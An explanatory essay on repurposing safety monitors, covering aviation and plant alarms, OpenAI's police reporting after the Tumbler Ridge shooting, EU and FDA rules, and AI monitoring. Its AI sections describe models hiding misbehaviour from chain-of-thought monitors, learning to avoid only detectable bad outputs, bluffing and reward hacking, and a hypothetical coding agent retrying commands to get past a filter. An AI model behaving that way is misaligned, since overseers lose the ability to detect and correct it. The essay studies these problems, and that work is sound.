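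The response to an alarm matters for software agents too. Mou and colleagues tested TS-Guard on AgentDojo with an agent that faced planted instructions. The agent completed 27% of its users' tasks with no monitor, 21% when an alarm ended the task, and 43% when it instead received the monitor's explanation and could choose another step. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time with either response, compared with 56% without a monitor. The setup that ended tasks also included a separate input filter, which may account for some of the difference in completed tasks, but the difference is large.

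### Three measures of a monitor's effect

Hit rates and false-alarm rates treat every error as equally serious. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take account of consequences. They score each outcome twice, once for safety and once for how much of the job gets done, and then average over all the test cases:

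- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score of a system that makes no errors minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the job score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest scoring, a missed hazard loses one safety point and a false alarm loses one job point. In 1,000 cases, the monitor from the opening example caught 18 of 20 hazards and raised 49 false alarms, so it has a safety gain of 0.018, a residual hazard of 0.002 and an availability cost of 0.049. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.020. Readers can use this as a check, because the sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same cases.

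More realistic scoring can give more weight to missing a pedestrian in the road than to missing one on the pavement. It can also count the danger of reacting to a false alarm, so a bad monitor can have a negative safety gain. Guerin and colleagues stress that the results hold only for the model and operating conditions tested, and that the same type of monitor may perform differently elsewhere.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the measures to monitors for a program that finds objects in pictures from a car's camera. The monitors used the weather, time of day, type of road and picture quality to judge whether the program was likely to miss an object. The researchers first counted every missed object as an error, then counted only misses that could make the car hit a stopped car ahead. The table gives the results for these dangerous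 misses, per 1,000 pictures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0 | 5.0 | 32 |

The neural network prevented most of the dangerous misses, but only by raising needless alarms on 77% of the pictures. A car that used it would keep handing control back to the driver. The researchers' own monitor rarely interfered, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. By these measures, the car would have been slightly better off with no monitor.

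Salvi and colleagues nevertheless claim that their monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. They attribute the low gain to testing the program only in conditions where it was already reliable, which left little to improve. This is plausible for the dangerous misses, of which there were only around ten. It is less convincing for missed objects in general, where their monitor had a safety gain of 18 per 1,000 pictures and left a residual hazard of 397. The sums also vary between rows, from 3.8 to 5.7 in this table, when they should be equal. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little, but the difference in availability cost is too large to be affected.

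### Asking a misuse detector to warn the police

AI companies scan conversations to enforce their own rules, and usually close the account after a serious violation. Some also report users to the police, who then use the monitor's output for a response with much heavier consequences. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had planned for such reports. In a statement that Al-Sibai quotes in the magazine Futurism, it said a small team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning harm, and might tell the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

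On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse connected with violence, but had not told the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* reports that Canadian police confirmed the company contacted them after the shootings. According to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), the provincial government said that OpenAI staff met one of its representatives the day after the attack without mentioning the account. The staff asked for a police contact the following day.

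OpenAI gave its explanation on 26 February in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). The company had not seen "credible or imminent planning" in the chats, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. It had since loosened its criteria because there can be a risk of an attack even when a user does not mention the target, means and timing. OpenAI wrote that it would report the account to police under the new criteria. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

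So the monitor did its original job of finding an account that broke the rules. OpenAI did not warn anyone because its staff applied a higher threshold when deciding whether to involve the police, and a better detector would not have changed that decision.

The case for a lower threshold is that a miss can be terrible and people may reveal little to a chatbot. The police may also know things that the company doesn't. They had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns, so a vague but violent conversation might have meant more to them than it did to OpenAI. But those visits had not prevented the attack, and nobody can tell whether a report in June would have.

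The case against using AI monitors for tasks they were not built for is that many more harmless people would come under suspicion. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says he expects this in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). He recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images flagged parents who had photographed their children in the bath, and that innocent people struggled to get off no-fly lists. He thinks companies that want to detect dangerous users need to build a separate system.

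A made-up example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 90 people who are planning an attack and 100,000 who are writing fiction, joking or venting. Under a strict rule, reviewers report half of the people planning an attack and 1% of the others. Under a looser rule, they report 80% and 5%.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people reported | 45 | 72 |
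| Harmless people reported | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 1.4% |

The looser rule identifies another 27 dangerous people but also reports another 4,000 harmless ones. That may well be worthwhile if the police discreetly check each person's records, but probably not if they send armed officers to every door. The police would also have almost five times as many reports to deal with, and might give the serious ones less attention.

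OpenAI's assurance that it would report the account today is weak evidence that the new threshold is right, because almost any looser rule would catch a case the old rule is known to have missed. The minister's request that the company review every message it had flagged in the past year is a more useful test (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Such a review would show how many more people OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, but attacks are too rare for it to show how many the reports would prevent.

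Political pressure on OpenAI is mostly about threats it fails to report. By July the provincial government was planning legal action against the company for not telling the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). In September the province's attorney general asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*). A company that expects to be punished for missed threats but not for mistaken reports has good reason to report too many people. OpenAI has promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". To judge the new threshold, the public would need to know how many people the company reports and how many of them turn out to be harmless.

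## What happens when a monitor is used to reward or punish what it watches?

Managers and developers sometimes use a monitor's alarms to judge the people or AI models it checks. This gives people a reason to avoid setting it off, which they can do by working more safely or by making the record look better. Training can lead an AI model to set off fewer alarms even if it has no motive to avoid them, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer. In both cases, the number of alarms may fall faster than the number of real problems.

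### The "snitch" in air traffic control

In the mid-1980s the FAA installed software called the Operational Error Detection patch in the centres that control traffic between American airports. Controllers called it the "snitch". According to AVweb, when two aircraft under instrument flight rules came closer than the rules permitted, an alarm sounded at the area manager's desk and the computer printed a report. Unlike conflict alert, the snitch sounded only after separation had been lost, and it alerted the controllers' boss.

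The manager then had to decide who was at fault. Sometimes nobody was, for example when military aircraft were joining up in formation. If the controller was at fault, the manager immediately took them off their position and questioned them, and the error went on their record. They might lose their certification and have to retrain, or lose their job after repeated errors. Otherwise, the pilot was at fault and could expect a letter from the FAA. Controllers therefore had a strong reason to persuade the manager that the pilot had caused the problem. An FAA order (2002) still had a chapter on the detection program, next to one on grading the severity of errors.

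The FAA and the controllers' union disagreed about whether retraining was punishment. It could keep a controller off normal duties for two days to three weeks. The union called this serious discipline, while FAA managers said real penalties, such as loss of pay, were for extreme cases only. The disagreement lasted, and Paylor (2007) quotes an FAA official who says the organisation has a very strong safety culture and a union official who says it has a "blame and punishment culture" that has got worse over time.

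AVweb's columnist believes the snitch made controllers more cautious about spacing and workload, which caused more delays. He also thinks pilots received more violations, and that pilots and controllers, who used to work as a team, became adversaries. He gives no data for these claims. The extra caution is plausible, and it could greatly reduce the number of aircraft a route can handle. If controllers keep aircraft 7 miles apart where 5 would do, about 29% fewer can use the route in an hour. But a wider gap also leaves more room for mistakes, so the change may have made flying safer.

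The same column describes how fear of blame affects the way controllers respond to another alarm, which warns them that an aircraft is too low. A controller may be 99% certain that the aircraft is safe but will pass the warning on anyway, because staying silent before a crash could end their career. The pilot then gets an alarming and unnecessary message in the middle of an approach.

### What the error counts can and can't show

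The evidence about reporting is better. Recorded operational errors, which are losses of separation caused by controllers, rose by more than 50% in the 2010 fiscal year. The FAA attributed most of the increase to new programs that let staff report mistakes voluntarily without punishment. If that is right, many errors had previously gone unrecorded. The FAA had an interest in this explanation, since the alternative was that its controllers were making many more mistakes, but a change in reporting can easily have an effect this large. Suppose controllers make 1,000 errors one year and the FAA learns of 40% of them. The next year they make 900 and it learns of 70%. The recorded count rises by 58%, from 400 to 630, although controllers made fewer errors.

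Paylor describes non-punitive reporting as a cornerstone of safety management in British air traffic control. The case for it is that managers can learn from an error only if they hear about it. The snitch gave them another way to find out, because it recorded a loss of separation whether or not anyone wanted to report it. Voluntary reports would matter most where no software was checking for errors.

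Even when a loss of separation was detected automatically, people still had to decide who was to blame. The FAA counted it as an operational error if the controller had caused it and as a pilot deviation if the pilot had. AIN's *DOT Report* (2013) describes inconsistencies in how the FAA classified errors. On at least one occasion, the FAA blamed controllers for losses of separation and later decided that its own approved procedures had caused them. A manager under pressure to reduce controller errors could lower the count by classifying more events as the pilot's fault, even if aircraft stayed no farther apart.

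A simple count also treats very different events alike. Two aircraft flying in the same direction 4 miles apart could count as one error, and so could two aircraft seconds from a head-on collision. *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Guzzetti, 2013), a report from the US transport department's inspector general's office, found that data collection problems still limited those efforts. None of this evidence compares controllers before and after the snitch arrived, so the snitch's own effect on their behaviour remains uncertain.

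### Keeping only what the monitor doesn't flag

A monitor can become a poor measure even if nobody tries to evade it. Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A monitor flags 80 of the bad ones and 45 of the 900 good ones, so its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. The developer deletes the 125 flagged outputs and keeps the other 875, including the 20 bad ones the monitor missed.

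Only 20 of those 875 are bad, so the bad share has fallen from 10% to 2.3%. But the monitor missed all 20, so it will raise no alarms if the developer runs it again on the remaining outputs. It would also raise none if it had missed 60 bad outputs instead of 20, so the developer needs another way to find out how many are left.

The 45 good outputs are also gone. If many of them were about the same subject, such as medicine, a model trained on the rest will get fewer good examples on that subject.

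Deleting outputs doesn't change how well the monitor works on new ones from the same model. Training the model on the remaining outputs might, because it changes the model. Suppose bad outputs are either obvious or subtle, and the monitor flags all of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The table shows two possible results of training, again per 1,000 outputs.

| | Before training | Both kinds become rarer | Only the obvious kind becomes rarer |
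|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious bad outputs | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Subtle bad outputs | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| All bad outputs | 100 | 10 | 28 |
| Monitor's hit rate | 80% | 80% | 29% |

In the first case, the model has learned to avoid bad outputs in general, and the monitor is as accurate as before. In the second, the model has learned to avoid only the bad outputs the monitor can detect. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitor flags eight outputs in both cases, so the developer can't tell from its alarms which has happened.

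A held-out monitor, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for checking, can help. If it detects half of the obvious bad outputs and half of the subtle ones, it will flag 50 before training and either five or 14 afterwards. But if it detects half of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, it will flag four after training in both cases. A second monitor that learned from the same labels as the first might well miss the same things. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out monitor to choose between versions of the model, because that would gradually turn it into a training signal too.

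### Why developers try not to grade a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. The monitor can even be weaker than the model it checks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini for signs that it was exploiting flaws in programming tasks.

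A developer could also use such a monitor in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another AI model) scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Baker and colleagues found that training against a monitor of the chain of thought can reduce detected misbehaviour more than actual misbehaviour.

According to the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI recommended in March 2025 that developers of the most advanced models avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI accepted that such training might improve performance in the short run, and hoped that researchers would eventually find a way to do it without the drawbacks. Until then, it considered the reasoning more valuable as evidence than as a training target.

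Companies have found it hard to keep models' reasoning from graders, even when they intend to. OpenAI built a system to detect such mistakes and found that some graders had been given the chain of thought while it was training several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. Both figures come from *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that read OpenAI's account before publication.

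OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. A separate measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

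Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The reviewer was still concerned that average measures can't rule out a rare but important change. Suppose a model mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts in every million, far too few to show up in an average. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But training runs are so large that even a tiny share might teach the model not to mention such goals. The reviewer thought this was plausible but unlikely, with about a 3% chance.

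The review also depends on trust in OpenAI. The company added important details after Redwood Research asked for them, but according to the reviewer, the account would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking evidence.

### The 2026 guidelines

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published its first guidelines on what a safety case for training should contain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. Automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

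Under the guidelines, graders should still penalise models that try to exploit the tests, presumably for what the models do, while their reasoning is reserved for monitoring. A live monitor should also alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm. This division seems sensible, but it doesn't completely separate monitoring from selection. If developers adjust and restart a run every time the monitor raises an alarm, they will end up with a run that doesn't trigger it. This effect should be much weaker than that of grading millions of attempts, because developers make far fewer such decisions.

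OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects to revise them. They cover reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. The accidental grading suggests that a written rule is not enough without software that checks whether graders follow it.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it will remain useful for monitoring. Redwood Research says that rewarding a model's answers can also affect how it reasons, and that models often learn from the outputs of earlier models, whose reasoning may already have changed. It thinks it very plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how much they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved models'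 ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect indicators, but they expect the reasoning of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

This weakens the case for the ban a little, because developers may lose some of what they are trying to protect anyway. It also makes regular measurement more important. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now tests how well monitors detect unsafe behaviour during training and before a model's release.

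### Rewarding a model with readings from inside it

Some researchers argue that probes, a different type of monitor, can provide a good training signal. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, to estimate something such as the probability that a statement is false. Probes take little compute to run and often detect things that are hard to judge from the text alone. They are also the first layer of the monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), so it matters whether they still work after a developer has trained a model against them.

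In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. They asked the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model with web search checked the claims, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores formed part of the reward.

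The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model and did as well on standard tests. Scoring a correction with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the stronger model. The 58% is the sum of three effects:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which helped it with the rest of the answer.
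- 13 points came from the corrections fixing the claims they were about.

Most of the gain therefore depended on running the probes as monitors after training. The same monitoring and inserted corrections produced a reduction of around 31% in the original model, without the training.

During training, the reward probes ran on the activations of the original model as it processed the new model's text. This makes the rewards safer than they might seem, because the new model could not improve its score just by changing its own internal states. Prasad and colleagues also argue that a simple probe has fewer ways to go wrong than a large reward model, which can fit the same limited data in many different ways. But the new model's text can still change in ways that a probe misjudges. A fall in hallucinations shows that the training worked, but finding out whether the probes are still as accurate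 requires a separate check on the new model's outputs.

### Does a held-out check confirm the gains?

Wehner and Fritz (2025) included such a check in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They had a small version of Gemma without safety training write five replies to each of 10,000 abusive online comments. They then trained the model to prefer the reply that a probe rated least toxic over the one the probe rated most toxic, and compared this with training on the output of an ordinary text classifier.

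They then tested two probes that they had kept out of training, and two new ones trained afterwards on the changed model. The scores in the table show how well the probes ranked toxic replies above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

| Training signal | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
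| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training against probes made the model less toxic, and the held-out probes could still detect most of the toxic replies that remained. Even the probes used as rewards kept scores of 0.977 or more. Surprisingly, the held-out probes did worst when the researchers trained the model against the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning to prefer replies by their probe scores has to preserve the internal difference the probe measures, but they didn't test this.

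The comparison is less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers measured toxicity with the same text classifier that had supplied the training signal in the first row, so that row's 11% is the kind of figure that selection makes look better. If the classifier missed a toxic reply, the reply would count as harmless everywhere in the table, and the held-out probes could not reveal the error because they had learned from the classifier's labels. The toxicity rates come from only 100 comments, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy.

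Their second method was less successful. They trained the model to imitate toxic comments, as might happen with unfiltered social media text, and added a penalty whenever a probe detected toxicity. The share of toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used for the penalty scored 0.942 to 0.958 afterwards, compared with 0.974 for the model trained without it. New probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, so retraining the probes recovered most of the loss.

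Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers who can retrain their probes have little need for a large collection of them. But retraining requires new, correctly labeled examples. These are easy to get for toxicity, because a person can read a reply and judge it. For dishonesty, the developer may have no reliable way to label examples, which is often why they wanted a probe. Wehner and Fritz regard toxicity as a proof of concept and want others to test the method on dishonesty.

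A held-out check can measure the model's behaviour instead of using another probe. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains models to give reasoning that matches what influenced their answers. In one task, the researchers add a hint to a question and use a probe to detect whether it affected the answer. They also report a separate measure of the model's behaviour, to check that an improvement isn't just an artefact of the probe they trained with. A behavioural measure is less likely to share the probe's mistakes, although both still depend on the same task with hints.

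A held-out probe can also remain informative and still give wrong answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can teach a model to bluff. The paper trains a probe on the original model to detect whether it could solve a problem from the information given. It does not use the probe as a reward, and it applies the probe unchanged to the models after training.

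In ten runs where the training had gone wrong, the probe still ranked the two types of problem well, with scores between 0.92 and 0.99, but all its readings had shifted upwards. A reading above zero was supposed to mean that a problem was solvable. The average was now between 2 and 13 for unsolvable problems and between 22 and 27 for solvable ones, so the probe would have classified a typical unsolvable problem as solvable. A cutoff of about 17 would separate the averages again, but to find it the researchers needed problems they already knew to be solvable or unsolvable.

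## How should a second use be tested and approved?

Safety rules usually require a new assessment when a manufacturer announces a new purpose for its equipment. They have much less effect when users change the purpose themselves, as pilots did when they steered by the TCAS display and supervisors did when they used alarms to control tank filling. The rules for AI, medical devices and process plants all have this gap, though in different places. An organisation that wants to use a warning system for a new purpose therefore often has to arrange its own tests.

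### The purpose written in the instructions

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

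The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider can therefore report a monitor's performance correctly without testing any second use.

Someone who gives a system a new purpose can take over the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the new purpose makes an ordinary system high-risk, or when they make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. The new provider then needs a new assessment.

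The original provider must help by supplying technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. A company that reuses a monitor needs this information. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such an instruction takes on all the duties and may have to meet them without the provider's help.

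None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the July 2026 amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act will cover systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, and that separate terms apply to systems meant for public authorities. It isn't clear whether giving a system a new purpose without changing its design would count. Companies also have few agreed tests to use, because only one of the technical standards for high-risk AI had been published by October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

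Many second uses could fall outside these rules. If the new use isn't high-risk, nobody becomes a new provider. Using an unchanged system on new people could also fall outside them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a retailer whose AI tool ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using the tool for all its vacancies, the applicants are different, but the law doesn't clearly require a new assessment.

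It is also unclear when informal use by staff makes a company a provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with a general assistant whose maker forbids this. One lawyer it quotes calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become a high-risk provider without realising it. CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would turn many ordinary users into providers. But a high threshold would let staff use a monitor for serious new purposes without anyone testing it.

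Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. Having a person check the output doesn't avoid it either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But foreseeable misuse isn't in itself part of the intended purpose, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a user becomes a provider.

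The hardest cases involve several connected systems. In a hospital that CERRE describes, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the threshold for its alarms when it monitors patients on the ward for deterioration. The first system's provider then releases a planned update that makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and the ward monitor itself hasn't changed, but its alarms may become less accurate because they depend on the risk estimates. The draft guidelines treat such a combination as one system when classifying it, but that doesn't settle who has to retest the ward monitor.

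### What a doctor may do that a manufacturer may not

In the United States, makers of many medical devices must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and show that each device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k)* (2017), a manufacturer needs a new notification for a major change in intended use, or for any change, including an improvement, that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also look for unintended consequences, such as the effect of a new sterilisation method on the device's materials. Another FDA page also lists changes to the controls that prevent significant harm, which could include a patient monitor's alarm settings.

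A new kind of user can be enough to require a notification. Under the regulations reproduced in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Part 880*, some lower-risk devices are normally exempt, but the exemption ends if the maker intends a device used by professionals for lay people instead. This rule makes sense for alarms, since lay people may not know how to respond.

Doctors and nurses have much more freedom than manufacturers. Under the federal rule on intended use, published by eCFR, a firm doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that health care providers use its device that way. So if a hospital decides on its own to use a monitor on a new group of patients, the manufacturer needn't submit anything for that reason alone.

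Under the present system, nobody has to measure how well a device works in a new use. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* describes an alternative in which the FDA would have to approve every additional use. That would close the gap, but patients might wait years for a use that their doctors already had good reason to try.

Enforcement against manufacturers has limits too. AGG (2022), a law firm's note, describes a company that promoted a device for an unapproved use and didn't validate changes to it. The FDA seems to have found out through an inspection.

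### Control, protection and alarms in process plants

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in process plants, prohibits using a protective device for normal control if the device's failure would both upset the process and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The standard also distinguishes protection that has to act no more than once a year from protection that has to act more often, and requires plants to compare how often the protection actually has to act with how often they assumed it would.

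Counting the demands on a safety system can reveal a second use even when nobody has altered any equipment. If staff begin to end every filling with an emergency switch, the number of demands jumps, and the plant has to revise its risk calculation. But anyone is unlikely to count the demands when the change is only a habit, as it was at Buncefield.

Alarm-management standards apply a simpler test: whether the operator has to respond. Before an alarm goes into service, a team records its cause, the required response, the time available and the consequence of not responding. Giving the alarm another meaning requires another review. The horn in British train cabs would fail the response test wherever it sounds for a speed restriction that requires no action from the driver. The standards are less effective when operators informally give an existing alarm a new meaning, for example by using a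 high-level alarm as a timer.

### A chat filter for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a content filter to check messages to and from its customer-support chatbot. The company also has a coding agent that edits software and runs commands on its computers. An engineer proposes sending every command through the filter and pausing the agent whenever the filter raises an alarm. The company and its numbers are invented.

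Writing software isn't one of the areas listed in the EU AI Act, so the Act probably wouldn't require a new assessment unless the agent worked on something like critical infrastructure. The company could still follow ICAO's principle that each new application needs its own assessment. The company sets these requirements before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Step | The filter passes if |
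|---|---|
| 1. Restate the hazard, user, response and conditions | Two reviewers, working separately, agree on which sample commands are dangerous |
| 2. List what the sensor and display leave out | Few dangerous commands look identical to harmless ones |
| 3. Measure errors on the new cases | It catches at least 70% of each kind of dangerous command and stops no more than 0.1% of harmless ones |
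| 4. Recalculate the demands | Expected accidents fall, even after counting any checks the company plans to drop |
| 5. Test people's responses | Engineers stop staged dangerous commands and handle chat alarms as well as before |
| 6. Check the first function | The filter still passes its original chat tests |
| 7. Set a point for withdrawal | Someone has the authority to switch it off, and work can continue safely without it |

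The filter's designers built it to find harmful language, such as threats, so that the chatbot could refuse to reply. In the proposed use, the hazard is a command that destroys data, leaks secrets or goes beyond the agent's task. The user is an on-call engineer who has to decide whether the agent may continue. The inputs are computer commands instead of ordinary sentences. "Catch anything bad" would be too vague a description of the hazard for reviewers to apply consistently.

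The filter receives only the command, so an instruction to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder contains temporary files or the only copy of the customer records. No threshold can separate cases with identical inputs. If 20% of dangerous commands are identical to harmless ones, the filter can catch at most 80% of the dangerous commands without also stopping those harmless ones. The company could add the user's request and a list of files to the input, but it would then have to test the filter on this longer input. It also needs to check that the display gives the engineer enough information to decide, which an alarm that shows only "policy violation" doesn't do.

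To measure errors, the company collects 200 dangerous commands from past incidents and staged attacks, and 5,000 harmless ones from ordinary work. The filter catches 60 of the dangerous commands (30%) and stops 100 of the harmless ones (2%). The share of dangerous commands it catches depends heavily on where the danger comes from.

| Source of the danger | Commands | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for something harmful | 60 | 48 (80%) |
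| Planted instructions or the agent's own mistake | 140 | 12 (9%) |

Mou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real chat filters. The filter fails this step, so the company could now narrow its proposal to harmful requests, which resemble the filter's original job. But even that use hasn't clearly passed, because the false-alarm rate is 20 times the limit and, with 60 cases, the true hit rate could be from about 68% to 88%.

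If the company went ahead with the full proposal, the next step would show how much worse the results could get. Suppose the agent runs 5,000 commands a day, about 40 a year are dangerous, and every dangerous command that gets through causes an accident. Engineers currently approve each batch and stop 90% of the dangerous commands.

| Protection | Accidents a year |
|---|---|
| Engineers only | 4 |
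| Engineers and filter | 2.8 |
| Filter only | 28 |

The middle row assumes that engineers stay as careful as before and that they and the filter miss commands independently. If the company used the filter to justify dropping the engineers' approval, it would have seven times as many accidents as now. The filter would also raise about 100 false alarms a day, which would take five hours of an engineer's time at three minutes each. Only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real.

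The same engineer may also receive the filter's alarms about customer chats, including threats of suicide. To find out whether the new alarms interfere with these, the company could stage chat alarms during ordinary shifts while only half the engineers also get alarms from the coding agent. Small tests can mislead, because engineers who respond correctly to all 20 staged chat alarms could still be missing up to 14% of real ones. The company could also draw scenarios along a timeline, as researchers did for the horn in British train cabs, to look for points where an engineer might mistake one alarm for the other.

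The company also needs to test what people do when the filter does not block a command. It could stage dangerous commands that the filter is known to miss. If engineers used to stop 90% of these and now stop 80%, they are probably relying on the filter to find them. The company needs to test the agent's response to a block too, because the agent may try other commands until one gets through.

Even if the new use works, it can damage the original one. Suppose the company raises the filter's threshold to reduce false alarms from the agent, and the same setting applies to chats. When the company repeats the original chat tests, it finds that the hit rate for threats has fallen from 90% to 75%, which is a clear failure. A second copy of the filter with its own threshold would solve this, though the company would still have to check that 5,000 extra messages a day don't slow down the chatbot.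 CERRE lists changed safety thresholds and reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter an AI system's risk, and notes that adjusting a setting may do so without any change to the code.

The company should withdraw the filter if it raises more than ten false alarms a day for a week or fails a monthly test with staged commands, rather than wait for an accident. Even if four dangerous commands a year get past the engineers, there is a 37% chance that none will do so during a three-month trial. Whenever someone updates the agent or the filter, the company should suspend the use until it has repeated the tests. Engineers must keep approving commands throughout, so that the company still has this protection if it withdraws the filter.

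### When is an imperfect monitor better than none?

A monitor that misses most hazards can still be useful, but only if people don't relax too much. Suppose people catch a share g of hazards without the monitor and g₂ with it, and the monitor catches a share h. If they miss hazards independently, the monitor reduces accidents when

(1 − g₂)(1 − h) < 1 − g

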